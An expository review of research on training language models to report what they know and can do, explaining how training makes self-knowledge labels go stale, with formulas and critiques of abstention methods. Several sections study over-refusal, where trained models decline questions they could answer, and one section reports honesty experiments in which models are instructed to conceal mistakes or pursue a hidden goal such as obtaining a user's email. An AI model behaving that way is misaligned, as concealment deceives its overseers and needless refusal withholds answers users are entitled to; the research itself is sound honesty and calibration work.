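# Training language models on facts about themselves that the training changes

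## Why labels about a model go out of date during training

Developers can train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to make statements about itself, such as whether it knows the answer to a question, whether it can solve a problem, or how it would respond to a request. These statements are self-reports, and self-knowledge training is meant to make them accurate. Its labels, the answers it treats as correct, come from measuring the model. But training changes the model, so a label that was true when the model was measured can be false after training.

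*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a common recipe for training a model to admit ignorance rather than invent an answer. The developer asks the model every training question, keeps the right answer in the training data if the model gave it, and otherwise writes "I don't know". A trivia question that the model gets wrong ten times out of ten is therefore labeled "I don't know". Training on the whole set then improves the model's recall of facts it had only half learned, and by the end it could have answered the question. But the model learns to decline, because the label is still "I don't know".

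Zhu and colleagues call this dynamic conflict. They could not observe it directly, since a model that answers "I don't know" doesn't reveal what else it might have said. So they ran a separate round of training on questions the model already answered correctly and confidently, with no "I don't know" examples, then retested it on the original questions. Its accuracy had risen on many that it had mostly gotten wrong before. After training with the standard recipe, accuracy on the TriviaQA question set fell from 45 to 29 percent. They attribute the drop to both dynamic conflict and very similar questions having opposite labels.

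### How the training works

A model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions with the desired answers and adjusts the model until it reproduces those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely.

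Training data is on-policy if the model produced it in its current state, partway through training, and off-policy if it came from an earlier checkpoint, another model or a person. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the outputs, which here is the model.) Fine-tuning on a fixed file of labels is off-policy throughout.

In reinforcement learning the model keeps producing fresh answers, but the labels used to reward it can still go out of date. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. The decisions were on-policy, but the reward was +1 when a decision matched a label measured once on the initial model and −1 when it did not. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead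 drew a group of answers from the current model at each step and used that same group to judge whether the question was answerable, so the label was on-policy too. They did this because labels fixed in advance miss what they call the model's "continuously evolving capability".

### The problem stated exactly

A label records a fact f(q, M) that depends on a question q and a model M. For example, f(q, M) could be "yes" if M answers q correctly under some agreed test. The developer measures the labels on a model M0, and M1 is the model after training. Training pushes the model's self-report on q toward f(q, M0), but anyone who relies on the report wants f(q, M1). A label is stale when f(q, M0) and f(q, M1) differ. Drift is the change in the model's knowledge or behavior since the measurement.

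Most labels in machine learning don't depend on the model being trained. Paris is the capital of France whichever model is learning it. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) notes that people decide what counts as a harmless answer, but what counts as a known answer depends on the model. In self-knowledge training, the trained model, M1, is also partly a product of the labels. Training on f(q, M0), the labels that describe the original model M0, can itself move the model away from M0. So can other training that runs alongside, or a later update unrelated to self-reports.

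A label about what a model can answer depends partly on the test used to assign it. *REIN* (2026), which describes a method for training models to decline to answer, treats the line between questions a model can and cannot answer (the knowledge boundary) as relative to the current model, the number of answers sampled and the generation settings. In the self-assessment study, Yang and colleagues took five attempts per problem. They required one correct attempt for open-ended mathematics but three for multiple-choice science, where guessing succeeds more often. A different rule would have given different labels for the same model, so a comparison of M0 with M1 has to use the same rule for both.

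A stale label is also different from a noisy one. Suppose a model gets a question right 60 percent of the time and the rule requires at least three correct answers out of five. The model will be labeled "can answer" in about 68 percent of measurements, so two measurements of the same unchanged model will disagree about 43 percent of the time. Taking more samples from M0 reduces this noise but can't fix a stale label, because the measurement was right and the model has since changed.

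Drift in the labels is hard to tell apart from measurement noise without an estimate of the noise. Yang and colleagues compared labels from before and after their reinforcement learning in eight mathematics and coding settings and found that 4.5 percent had changed on average. They also estimated that measuring an unchanged model repeatedly would give 5.4 percent disagreement, so the changes are no more than noise would produce.

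Some facts about a model vary with the prompt even when the model stays the same. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The model predicted an 18 percent chance that it knew the answer. The prediction rose to 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Both predictions can be reasonable. Counting everything in the prompt as part of q ensures that f(q, M) changes over time only when M does.

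### Labels about questions and labels about answers

Researchers have tried to train this kind of self-knowledge into models since at least 2022, when two groups did it in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, drew 30 answers per trivia question and recorded how many were right. A question with 20 right answers went into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model, along with an added output that gave the probability of knowing. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 on elementary arithmetic to write its confidence next to its answer, as a percentage or a word. They aimed for calibration, meaning that answers given with 90 percent confidence should be right 90 percent of the time. Developers have long since surpassed the models in both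 studies, but the methods used to build the labels are still in use.

Kadavath and colleagues also distinguished judging whether a proposed answer is correct, which they describe as "a question about the world", from judging whether the model would get the question right, which they call "really a question about the model". Training can make only the second kind of label out of date. For example, "James Monroe" is the wrong answer to who was the third president of the United States, however much the model is trained. If the model stops giving that answer, the recorded example becomes off-policy and a poorer guide to the model's present mistakes, but its label remains true.

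Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on examples that each paired one of its recorded answers with a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on that whole type of problem, so it described the model rather than the individual answer. They kept the recorded answers fixed and judged the model's stated confidence against them. In a footnote, they acknowledge that training for calibration can change a model's accuracy, but they set this aside because a large effect was unlikely on their tasks. That seems fair for an experiment on recorded answers, but it does not carry over to a model that has to both answer new questions and report on itself after training.

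*Alignment for Honesty* comes closer to the problem by tabulating how a model's responses change between correct, wrong and "I don't know" from one version to the next. After training, the model could answer some questions that the earlier version had answered wrongly or declined. The paper notes these cases but leaves them for later research.

### What a model knows, can do and tends to do

Labels about what a model knows are the most familiar case, because training can add a fact, make it easier to recall, or erase it. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, give the example of a model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" between two checkpoints. The low confidence that suited the earlier checkpoint is too low for the later one. If the model instead forgets a fact that is still labelled "known", training on that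 label teaches it to claim knowledge it no longer has.

Ability is harder to measure, since solving a problem takes several steps and can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Training models to judge their own ability has a practical use, because Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances on a task. But this training can damage the ability being judged. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on bare "solve" or "delegate" labels for science questions, its decisions matched the original labels more and more closely while its ability to solve the problems declined. A developer who tracked only agreement with the training labels would have seen steady improvement. Yang and colleagues therefore measured every trained model's ability again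 before scoring its self-assessments.

The correct label for a model's tendency is whatever the model does when it receives the prompt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses, such as whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options or what the second character of their output would be. They noticed that this training slightly changed the behavior the models were learning to predict, so when they trained a second model to predict the first, they used the first model's behavior after the change.

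*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the label is an explanation. A model answers A to a multiple-choice question that contains the hint "A", but answers B when the hint is removed. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the model's answer from A to B. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint, so the old explanation is false, even though the question, the hint and the right answer have not changed. This kind of explanation describes the model's responses both with and without the hint, so a change in either response can make it out of date.

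### How much accuracy stale labels cost

For yes/no facts the cost is easy to work out under one assumption. Let a be the probability that a report matches the old label, and d the share of facts that have flipped since the measurement. A report is right about the current model in two cases. It can match the old label on a fact that has not flipped, which happens with probability a(1 − d). Or it can miss the old label on a fact that has flipped, so that the two errors cancel, which happens with probability (1 − a)d. Altogether:

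accuracy about the current model = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

With a = 0.9 and d = 0.15, the formula gives 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78, so a model that looks 90 percent accurate against its training labels is 78 percent accurate about itself. The formula simplifies to a − d(2a − 1), which shows that drift lowers accuracy more when the model has learned its labels better, and has no effect when the model reports at random (a = 0.5).

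The average does not show how much accuracy differs between facts that have flipped and facts that have not. In this example, the reports are still 90 percent accurate on facts that have not flipped, but 10 percent accurate on those that have. Wang and colleagues show a similar pattern with confidence scores. They took an earlier checkpoint's confidence on each TriviaQA question and reused it unchanged for later checkpoints. They then measured the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. Over all questions, the copied scores reached about 0.83 to 0.85, because most of what one checkpoint knows the next one knows too. On questions that one checkpoint got right and the other got wrong, the result was necessarily exactly 0.5, because the right and wrong answers to each question had the same score.

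The formula assumes independence, meaning that reports fail to match the old label equally often on flipped and unflipped facts. This is plausible if the model judges mainly by how hard a question looks, because the question looks the same after the update. Kadavath and colleagues worried about this possibility and compared two models on questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's predicted chance of knowing the answer was only about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right, so the predictions reflected some knowledge specific to the model, but not much.

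Tracking, in which a model's reports change to match it when it changes, would break the assumption. The reports would then differ from the old labels mainly on the facts that flipped. Suppose 15 percent of the facts flipped and the reports still match 90 percent of the old labels. The reports are 95 percent accurate about the current model if every mismatch falls on a flipped fact, but 75 percent accurate if every mismatch falls on an unflipped one. The score against the training labels is the same in both cases. Binder et al. and Guo et al. both report some tracking in their experiments.

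However, a result above 0.78 would not establish tracking. Questions near the boundary of a model's knowledge are probably both the most likely to flip and the hardest to learn a label for, so mismatches and flips would coincide even if the model tracked nothing. It is more informative to look only at the facts that flipped and check whether the reports match the new fact more often than the old one, allowing for noisy labels.

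## How training changes what a model knows and does

Most measurements of how a model changes during self-knowledge training come from work on abstention, where developers train a model to decline questions it can't answer. Fine-tuning helps a model recall some answers it used to get wrong and makes it forget others. In at least one experiment, the self-report training itself caused the forgetting.

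### The standard recipe for teaching abstention

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that much of this work builds on. They asked the original model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. In their main version, they kept the correct answer to every question and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They also tried replacing the correct answer with an expression of uncertainty when the model had been wrong. Many later researchers use this simpler form, with "I don't know" as the replacement.

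Labels in both forms can become inaccurate during training. An "I am unsure" example teaches the model an answer it doesn't know while also teaching it to doubt that answer, so the doubt becomes less accurate as the model learns the fact. An "I don't know" example doesn't include the answer, so its label becomes inaccurate only if other training helps the model recall it.

R-Tuning was very effective at getting models to decline to answer. On three sets of questions that have no answer, for example because they rest on a false premise, LLaMA-7B declined 2 to 17 percent of the time before training and 95 to 99 percent afterwards. But the accuracy measure counted only the questions a model answered, so it did not penalize a model for declining too often. Zhang and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that models trained on answers plus uncertainty labels answered more accurately than models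 trained on answers alone, which means that training on the labels improved the ability they described.

### Why trained models decline too often

Zhu and colleagues tried to explain why models trained to say "I don't know" refuse questions they could have answered. They blame two problems in the training data. Only one of these involves outdated labels: dynamic conflict, their name for when the "I don't know" labels no longer match what the model knows because training has changed it.

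The other problem, static conflict, arises when very similar questions get opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Chicago" when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport and which has Chicago Rockford International Airport. The first answer is right and stays in the training data, but the second is wrong because the airport is in Rockford, so its label becomes "I don't know". Because the model represents the two questions internally in nearly the same way, learning to decline one makes it more likely to decline the other. Measuring the model again would not help, because both labels are already accurate for the current model.

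To reduce static conflict, they select questions by the model's certainty as well as its correctness, keeping the known questions on which it is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. This leaves fewer near-identical pairs with opposite labels. They argue that a small shift in how the model represents a question can flip its answer from right to wrong, while its certainty changes gradually. The mathematical version of this argument is loose, because the probability of the right answer also changes gradually, and the jump comes from turning that probability into a yes-or-no label.

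### Predicting which labels will go stale

For dynamic conflict, Zhu and colleagues try to predict the drift before the real training starts. Their method, CRaFT, has five steps:

1. Measure the initial model's correctness and certainty on every training question. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For open-ended questions, it is the share of ten sampled answers that are right.
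2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers reliably. They call this rehearsal training.
3. Measure the copy on all the questions again.
4. Among the questions that the initial model usually got wrong, discard those whose correctness rose. These are the ones whose "I don't know" label is likely to go stale.
5. Select from the remaining questions by certainty, and fine-tune the initial model on them. The copy has no further use.

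The printed formula for step 4 is almost certainly a misprint. It subtracts the initial model's certainty from the copy's correctness. On multiple-choice questions, certainty as Zhu and colleagues define it is never above zero and correctness is never below zero, so the difference would never be negative and step 4 would discard every "I don't know" example. Their appendix defines the change as correctness after rehearsal minus correctness before, which fits the rest of the method.

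The paper is less clear about questions whose correctness stays the same. The written algorithm keeps an "I don't know" example only if correctness fell, while a figure caption describes removing only the examples whose correctness rose. An open-ended question that the model gets wrong on all ten attempts can't score any lower, so the written algorithm would throw out the questions that the model knows least about.

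### How much correctness changed

The main result is for LLaMA3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The model initially gave the right option less than 50 percent probability on 5,175 of 14,042 questions. After rehearsal on 1,000 examples, that probability rose on 3,571 of those questions, or 69 percent. With other amounts of rehearsal, it rose on between 63 and 69 percent.

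The 69 percent figure includes even a rise from 20 to 21 percent, which leaves "I don't know" as good a label as it was before, so it is not the share of labels that went stale. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many questions crossed the 50 percent line, which would show how many labels had changed. Their counts also imply that the probability rose on only 13 percent of the questions that started at 50 percent or above. Training that only made the model less sure of its choices would tend to produce the same pattern, because it would raise many low probabilities and lower high ones without adding any knowledge.

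The share was much lower on the open-ended TriviaQA questions. Of the 42,457 that the model initially got right less than half the time, about 12 percent improved after rehearsal on 200, 1,000 or 3,000 examples, and 22.5 percent improved after rehearsal on 8,000. Some of this is probably noise from drawing only ten answers per question. If a model gets a question right 30 percent of the time and doesn't change, a second set of ten answers will score higher than the first about 40 percent of the time. The share also barely moved between 200 and 3,000 examples, as one would expect if much of the improvement were noise. The increase at 8,000 looks more like real drift. Measuring the unchanged model a second time, as Yang and colleagues did in their self-assessment study, would have shown how much was noise.

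Rehearsal also only approximates the training that follows. It contains no refusals. For LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, it used 1,000 examples, compared with 10,000 in the final training, and adjusted the model in steps one eighth as large. The final model may therefore change more than the rehearsed copy did, or in different ways.

### Whether removing these labels helps

Zhu and colleagues judge each trained model by a single score that combines right and wrong answers. Their definition is geometric, but it works out as:

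score = right − wrong × (initial right ÷ initial wrong)

Before the training, LLaMA3-8B answered 66.8 percent of MMLU questions correctly and 33.1 percent incorrectly. The scoring is designed to give this initial model zero, so each wrong answer subtracts about twice as much as a right answer adds. A model that declined every question would also score zero.

On this score CRaFT beat the standard recipe in all eight comparisons, across two models and four sets of questions. But in seven of the eight it gave fewer right answers, and came out ahead because it also gave fewer wrong ones. For LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, right answers fell from 63.9 to 53.3 percent and wrong answers from 21.6 to 9.6 percent, while the share of questions left unanswered rose from 14.5 to 37.1 percent. That may be a good trade where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but it is odd for a method meant to stop models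 from declining too often.

The table shows the effect of the drift filter in step 4. Both versions select questions by certainty, but only the second removes questions on which the model's accuracy rose during rehearsal. ARC-c is a multiple-choice science test, and Natural Questions is a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Model and test | Without filter: right / wrong | Score | With filter: right / wrong | Score |
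|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 39.7 / 31.0 | 13.0 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC-c | 51.4 / 32.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 / 35.9 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 45.2 / 20.5 | 21.1 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Natural Questions | 21.2 / 38.8 | 5.2 | 15.8 / 22.4 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 57.5 / 15.3 | 27.2 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-c | 75.8 / 14.9 | 13.9 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 21.4 |
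| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 49.1 / 18.0 | 12.8 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | 22.3 / 41.6 | −5.8 | 19.0 / 27.5 | 0.4 |

The filter slightly lowered the score for LLaMA2-7B on the two multiple-choice tests and raised it in the other six rows. If stale "I don't know" labels were the main reason for unnecessary refusals, removing them should have led the models to answer more questions correctly. That happened only in the two rows where the score fell, and wrong answers rose there too. In the other six rows, the filter made the models decline more often.

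The two versions may also have differed in how many "I don't know" examples they used. The stated recipe for MMLU uses 4,000, but if the cut-off for an unknown question was 50 percent, the filter would have left LLaMA3-8B with only about 1,600 candidates. The experiments make a reasonable case that the filter selects better training examples, but they are weak evidence that stale labels cause much of the over-refusal.

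### What later methods changed

Several of the same researchers then tried a different approach. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, dropped the rehearsal and the second measurement and used gradients instead. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which learning from it would push the model's internal numbers. GRAIT keeps the "I don't know" examples whose gradients point most nearly in the average direction for all such examples. It then gives each one a weight that grows with:

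g · (average gradient on unknown questions − average gradient on known questions)

Here g is the example's own gradient, and both averages are for teaching the model to say "I don't know". An example gets less weight if it would also push the model to decline questions it can answer.

GRAIT scored higher than CRaFT in seven of eight comparisons, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the models were trained. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA throughout, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added numbers. With LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, GRAIT scored 18.5 and CRaFT 2.0, whereas CRaFT had scored 21.5 in its original test, which adjusted the whole model. GRAIT's results also depended heavily on which known questions were used. Its MMLU score fell from 36.4 to 20.0, about the same as the standard recipe's 20.4, when the known questions were selected at random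 rather than being the ones the model answered most reliably.

GRAIT handles stale labels less well than CRaFT because it sorts questions into known and unknown only once, using the initial model. GRAIT acknowledges that it treats training as static. It also found that the examples that pushed a model hardest to decline unknown questions tended to push it hardest to decline known ones (correlation 0.886). GRAIT concludes that selecting and weighting examples can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

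In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) remove ambiguous questions instead. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether it will answer a question correctly, then fine-tune only on the quarter of questions farthest from the classifier's dividing line. With Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, this method scored 77.1 on their combined measure of answering and abstaining, compared with 74.4 for R-Tuning. The probe learns from the initial model's answers, so these labels can become outdated during training too. Labels for questions far from the line are probably less likely to flip, which would give some protection against drift, but An and colleagues did not test this.

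The evaluations can also rely on outdated labels. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) labels test questions as known or unknown by whether the initial model answered them correctly, then scores the trained model against those labels. An and colleagues do the same, and their scoring table has no entry for a question that the initial model got wrong and the trained model gets right. If the trained model has learned the answer but declines to give it, that counts as a correct abstention. CRaFT's score counts only right and wrong answers, which avoids this problem but means it can't show whether a particular refusal was justified.

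Researchers still know little about how abstention develops during fine-tuning, even after CRaFT and GRAIT, according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). The paper traces abstention back to individual training examples.

### How new facts displace old ones

In the cases so far, a model learns to answer a question labeled "unknown". The opposite error, in which a model can no longer answer a question labeled "known", is easier to demonstrate. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know makes it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the result and investigated its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

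They tested each question 20 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if the model was consistently right and unknown if it was never right, and they excluded the rest. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tracked its accuracy on highly known facts that were not in the training data.

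Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93 percent in the first passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78 percent by the end of training as the model absorbed the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, accuracy finished at 96 percent. So the new facts caused the loss, and fine-tuning on its own caused very little. If a developer had labeled the held-out facts "known" before training, about 22 percent of those labels would have been wrong afterwards, compared with 4 percent after training on the known facts alone.

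The losses were mostly among facts that resembled the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places, such as a town called Bergadena in Greece, and tested its knowledge of real places. With 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on the real ones dropped by 10.3 points when the invented names were built from pieces of real place names, and by 2.1 points when they were random identifiers. With a million, accuracy dropped by 39 points for the realistic names and by no more than 4 for the identifiers. If the model were just running out of capacity, both kinds of name should have caused similar losses.

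They explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores each fact by linking a vector for the subject (its key) to a vector for the answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of any answer to an old question by approximately:

change = learning rate × answer term × overlap between the new key and the old key

The answer term measures how strongly the step pushes toward or away from a given answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for every subject whose key overlaps with Bergadena's. Milan's key overlaps substantially, so after enough of these steps "Greece" can score higher than "Italy" for Milan. Training on a random identifier barely changes that fact, because the identifier's key is unlike Milan's. The model loses an old fact when the accumulated push exceeds the right answer's initial lead, so it loses facts with small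 leads first.

This simplified account predicts which facts a model is most likely to lose, but not how many. It could still be useful for labels, because developers can measure the overlap before training starts. A developer who can't retest everything could start by retesting the "known" labels for subjects similar to those in the new data.

Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to limit the losses. In self-distillation, they saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalized the model during further training if its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The drop on held-out facts shrank from 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. In the second method, they trained only the attention layers, which move information between words. This protected the old facts about equally well, but the model learned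 almost none of the new ones.

Losses were smaller when the training data was more ordinary. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, the model's accuracy on held-out facts fell 2.6 points. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above its starting level. Self-distillation therefore prevented most of the forgetting, but the model's measured knowledge still changed.

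A wrong answer after training does not prove that the model has lost the fact. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the interference may damage the model's recall but leave the knowledge itself in place. Answers are enough to label whether the model answers correctly, but they can't show whether it still has the fact stored.

Fine-tuning can also change how readily a model abstains from a question without changing what it knows about it. *SEAT* (2025) reports that after Llama3-8B learned one set of invented facts, it confidently answered questions about a different invented set, which the original model would have declined to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compares successive released checkpoints of the open model Tülu 3 and finds that it became much less likely to abstain on questions with missing context after supervised fine-tuning. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics and other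 checkable tasks made abstention worse. In such cases, a label saying that the model doesn't know the answer can remain true even after the model stops saying so.

### When training a model to admit errors creates errors

Self-report fine-tuning, a method for making models more honest, deliberately changes the model's answers, which abstention training usually does not set out to do. Each training example is a short dialogue in which the model answers a factual question, wrongly in half the cases, and is then asked whether it lied. The correct reply is to confess if the first answer was wrong and to stand by it otherwise. The training covers both the factual answer and the reply about lying, so the model practices giving wrong answers as well as admitting to them.

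In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report how this training affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked the model each question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40 and 80 percent of the time. One version of the training used the model's own wrong answers from those ten attempts. The other used planted errors, wrong answers that the model had never given. Both versions used the same questions and dialogue format.

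They then tested the trained models on separate factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The model trained on planted errors got 48 percent of them wrong, and the model trained on its own errors got 11 percent wrong. A model trained with the original recipe, which also uses planted errors, got 43 percent wrong.

The post gives two error rates for the untrained model on these questions, "essentially 0%" in the introduction and 9 percent in the results, and does not explain the difference. The model had already answered these questions correctly, so its error rate on that first attempt was zero by definition. The 9 percent may come from asking the questions again, since a model doesn't always repeat its answer. If so, 9 percent is the fairer baseline, and training on the model's own errors added about 2 percentage points of error, compared with 39 for planted errors.

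The 48 percent is also close to the share of wrong answers in the training dialogues, so GPT-4.1 may have learned to answer wrongly about half the time rather than forgotten the facts. That would be a change in what the model does more than in what it knows, but outsiders can't inspect GPT-4.1's internals to check. Either way, a list, made before the training, of the questions the model answers correctly would be wrong about nearly half of them afterward.

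Training a model on its own errors taught it a narrower kind of honesty than training it on planted errors. In one test, Chaurasia and colleagues gave the models a right or wrong answer, instructed them to argue for it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer had been truthful. The model trained on planted errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, no better than for the untrained model. In another test, the models acted as tutors with a hidden goal, such as getting the user's email address. When asked directly, the model trained on planted errors admitted the goal almost every time it should have, and the one trained on its own errors did much worse.

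Chaurasia and colleagues could not find out why. They suspected that the model believes its errors, so confessing to them doesn't teach it to admit a known falsehood. But the results were nearly identical for errors the model made often and errors it made rarely. The trained models also hadn't learned to disown only their own answers, since both rejected wrong answers from elsewhere 89 percent of the time.

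They conclude that training with planted errors is suitable for auditing a model but not for producing one that people will use. The results come from a single model and mostly from a single training run per version. The gap between 48 and 11 percent is probably too large to be chance, and the 43 percent from the original recipe also suggests that the gap is real, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for other models.

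## Repeated relabeling and whether it settles

A developer can deal with stale labels by measuring the model again after training, replacing the old labels and training once more. If each round changes the model less than the one before, the model's reports about itself gradually become accurate. Otherwise, each round corrects the last round's errors but introduces new ones.

The developer can run this loop by training the latest model further each time, so that the changes accumulate, or by returning to the original model, M0, and training it on the newest labels. With the second method, M1 and M2 may both differ a lot from M0 but closely resemble each other, because they share a starting point and most of their labels. The accuracy of M2's reports depends on this resemblance, because M2 is trained on labels that come from measuring M1.

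### Lag and cost

The labels are always one round behind, because each new model is trained on measurements of the previous one. The earlier formula for accuracy about the current model, a − d(2a − 1), still applies under the same independence assumption, but d is now the share of facts that flipped in the latest round. With a = 0.9, accuracy rises from the earlier 78 percent to 86 percent if the latest round flipped 5 percent of the facts, and to 89 percent if it flipped 1 percent. If every round flips 15 percent, accuracy stays at 78 percent no matter how many rounds are run.

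The developer also has to repeat the whole measurement every round. Gao and colleagues point out that abstention labels require extensive probing of each specific model, and a round of training in effect produces a different model. Yang and colleagues sampled five attempts per problem in their self-assessment study, while *TruthRL* (2025) describes sampling 256 answers to each training question and labeling it unknown only if all 256 were wrong. For 10,000 questions, five samples each would mean 50,000 answers per round, and 256 would mean 2.56 million. Taking fewer samples makes the labels noisier, and noisy labels keep changing between rounds even after the model has stopped changing.

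### What repeated measurement has shown so far

Researchers have published very little on repeating this loop over several rounds with self-reports. The closest multi-round experiment is about knowledge. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted about 169,000 questions by whether Qwen2-7B's most likely answer was always, sometimes or never right across varied prompts. They trained the model on the questions it sometimes got right, sorted all the questions again, and repeated the process with the new categories. The model never learned to report these categories, so the experiment shows how quickly labels change between rounds but not whether reports would keep up with those changes.

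Li and colleagues found that 26 percent of the questions changed category in the first round and 8 percent in the second. The direction of the second-round changes suggests that the model was still changing, though more slowly. Measuring the untrained model twice also changed the category of about 10 percent of the questions, but 3,285 moved up from "sometimes" to "always" and 3,190 moved down, as one would expect from noise. In the second round, 6,131 moved up and 2,527 moved down. Some of the slowdown may be due to gentler training, since the second round started at half the learning rate and usually peaked within three passes through the data, compared with about eight in the first. Test accuracy rose from 29.9 percent to 33.0 and then 33.8, and further rounds did not improve it.

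Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested relabeling on actual self-reports, though within a single training run. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Most of the labels came from the initial model. In one comparison, they periodically recomputed the labels on the model being trained, and performance did not differ significantly. They had expected this because they thought LoRA's small updates would leave most of the models' behavior unchanged.

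Zeng and colleagues' results suggest another possible reason. A fine-tuned Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than a fine-tuned Llama model did, so the models may have been partly learning how language models in general react to edits. If so, labels from a slightly older version of the same model would work about as well as fresh ones. This is a good reason to skip relabeling on tasks like these, but it applies less to reports that depend heavily on the particular model.

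Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, explicitly treat self-knowledge training as a fixed-point problem, meaning a search for a model that stays the same when retrained on its own behavior. They write one round as:

next model = finetune(M0, behavior of the current model)

Blandfort and Pawar ran this for a single round on four models. Each model saw example questions and learned to predict how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer "Yes". They then tested the models on 40 new categories of question and measured each model's bias toward "yes", which is how much more often it endorsed a behavior when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and measured bias, where 1 is perfect, and how much the bias itself changed.

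| Model | Change in bias | Before training | After, against new behavior | After, against old behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 |

The last two columns nearly agree for the two models that changed least and differ most for Llama, which changed most. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Gemma almost reached a fixed point in one round, while Llama's predictions still partly describe its old behavior. If the paper's caption labels the columns correctly, the Llama figures don't fit that conclusion, because Llama's predictions match its new behavior better than its old behavior. If the columns are swapped, Llama fits the conclusion but Qwen doesn't. The experiment shows that one round can be nearly enough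 when behavior barely changes, but it can't show whether a second round would have helped Llama.

### Whether any report can stay true

The loop can settle only if some report remains true after the model has learned to give it. Economists faced the same problem with public forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (on prices) and Herbert Simon (on elections) replied that a forecast can in principle account for its own effect.

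Their argument carries over to self-reports by analogy. Let r be the success rate that a model learns to report for some type of problem, and let R(r) be its actual success rate after that training. The report is true if R(r) = r. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so R(r) − r is at least 0 when r = 0 and at most 0 when r = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the report never makes the success rate jump, the difference must equal 0 for some r from 0 to 1, so at least one report is true. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this result to many reports at once, even when each one affects the others.

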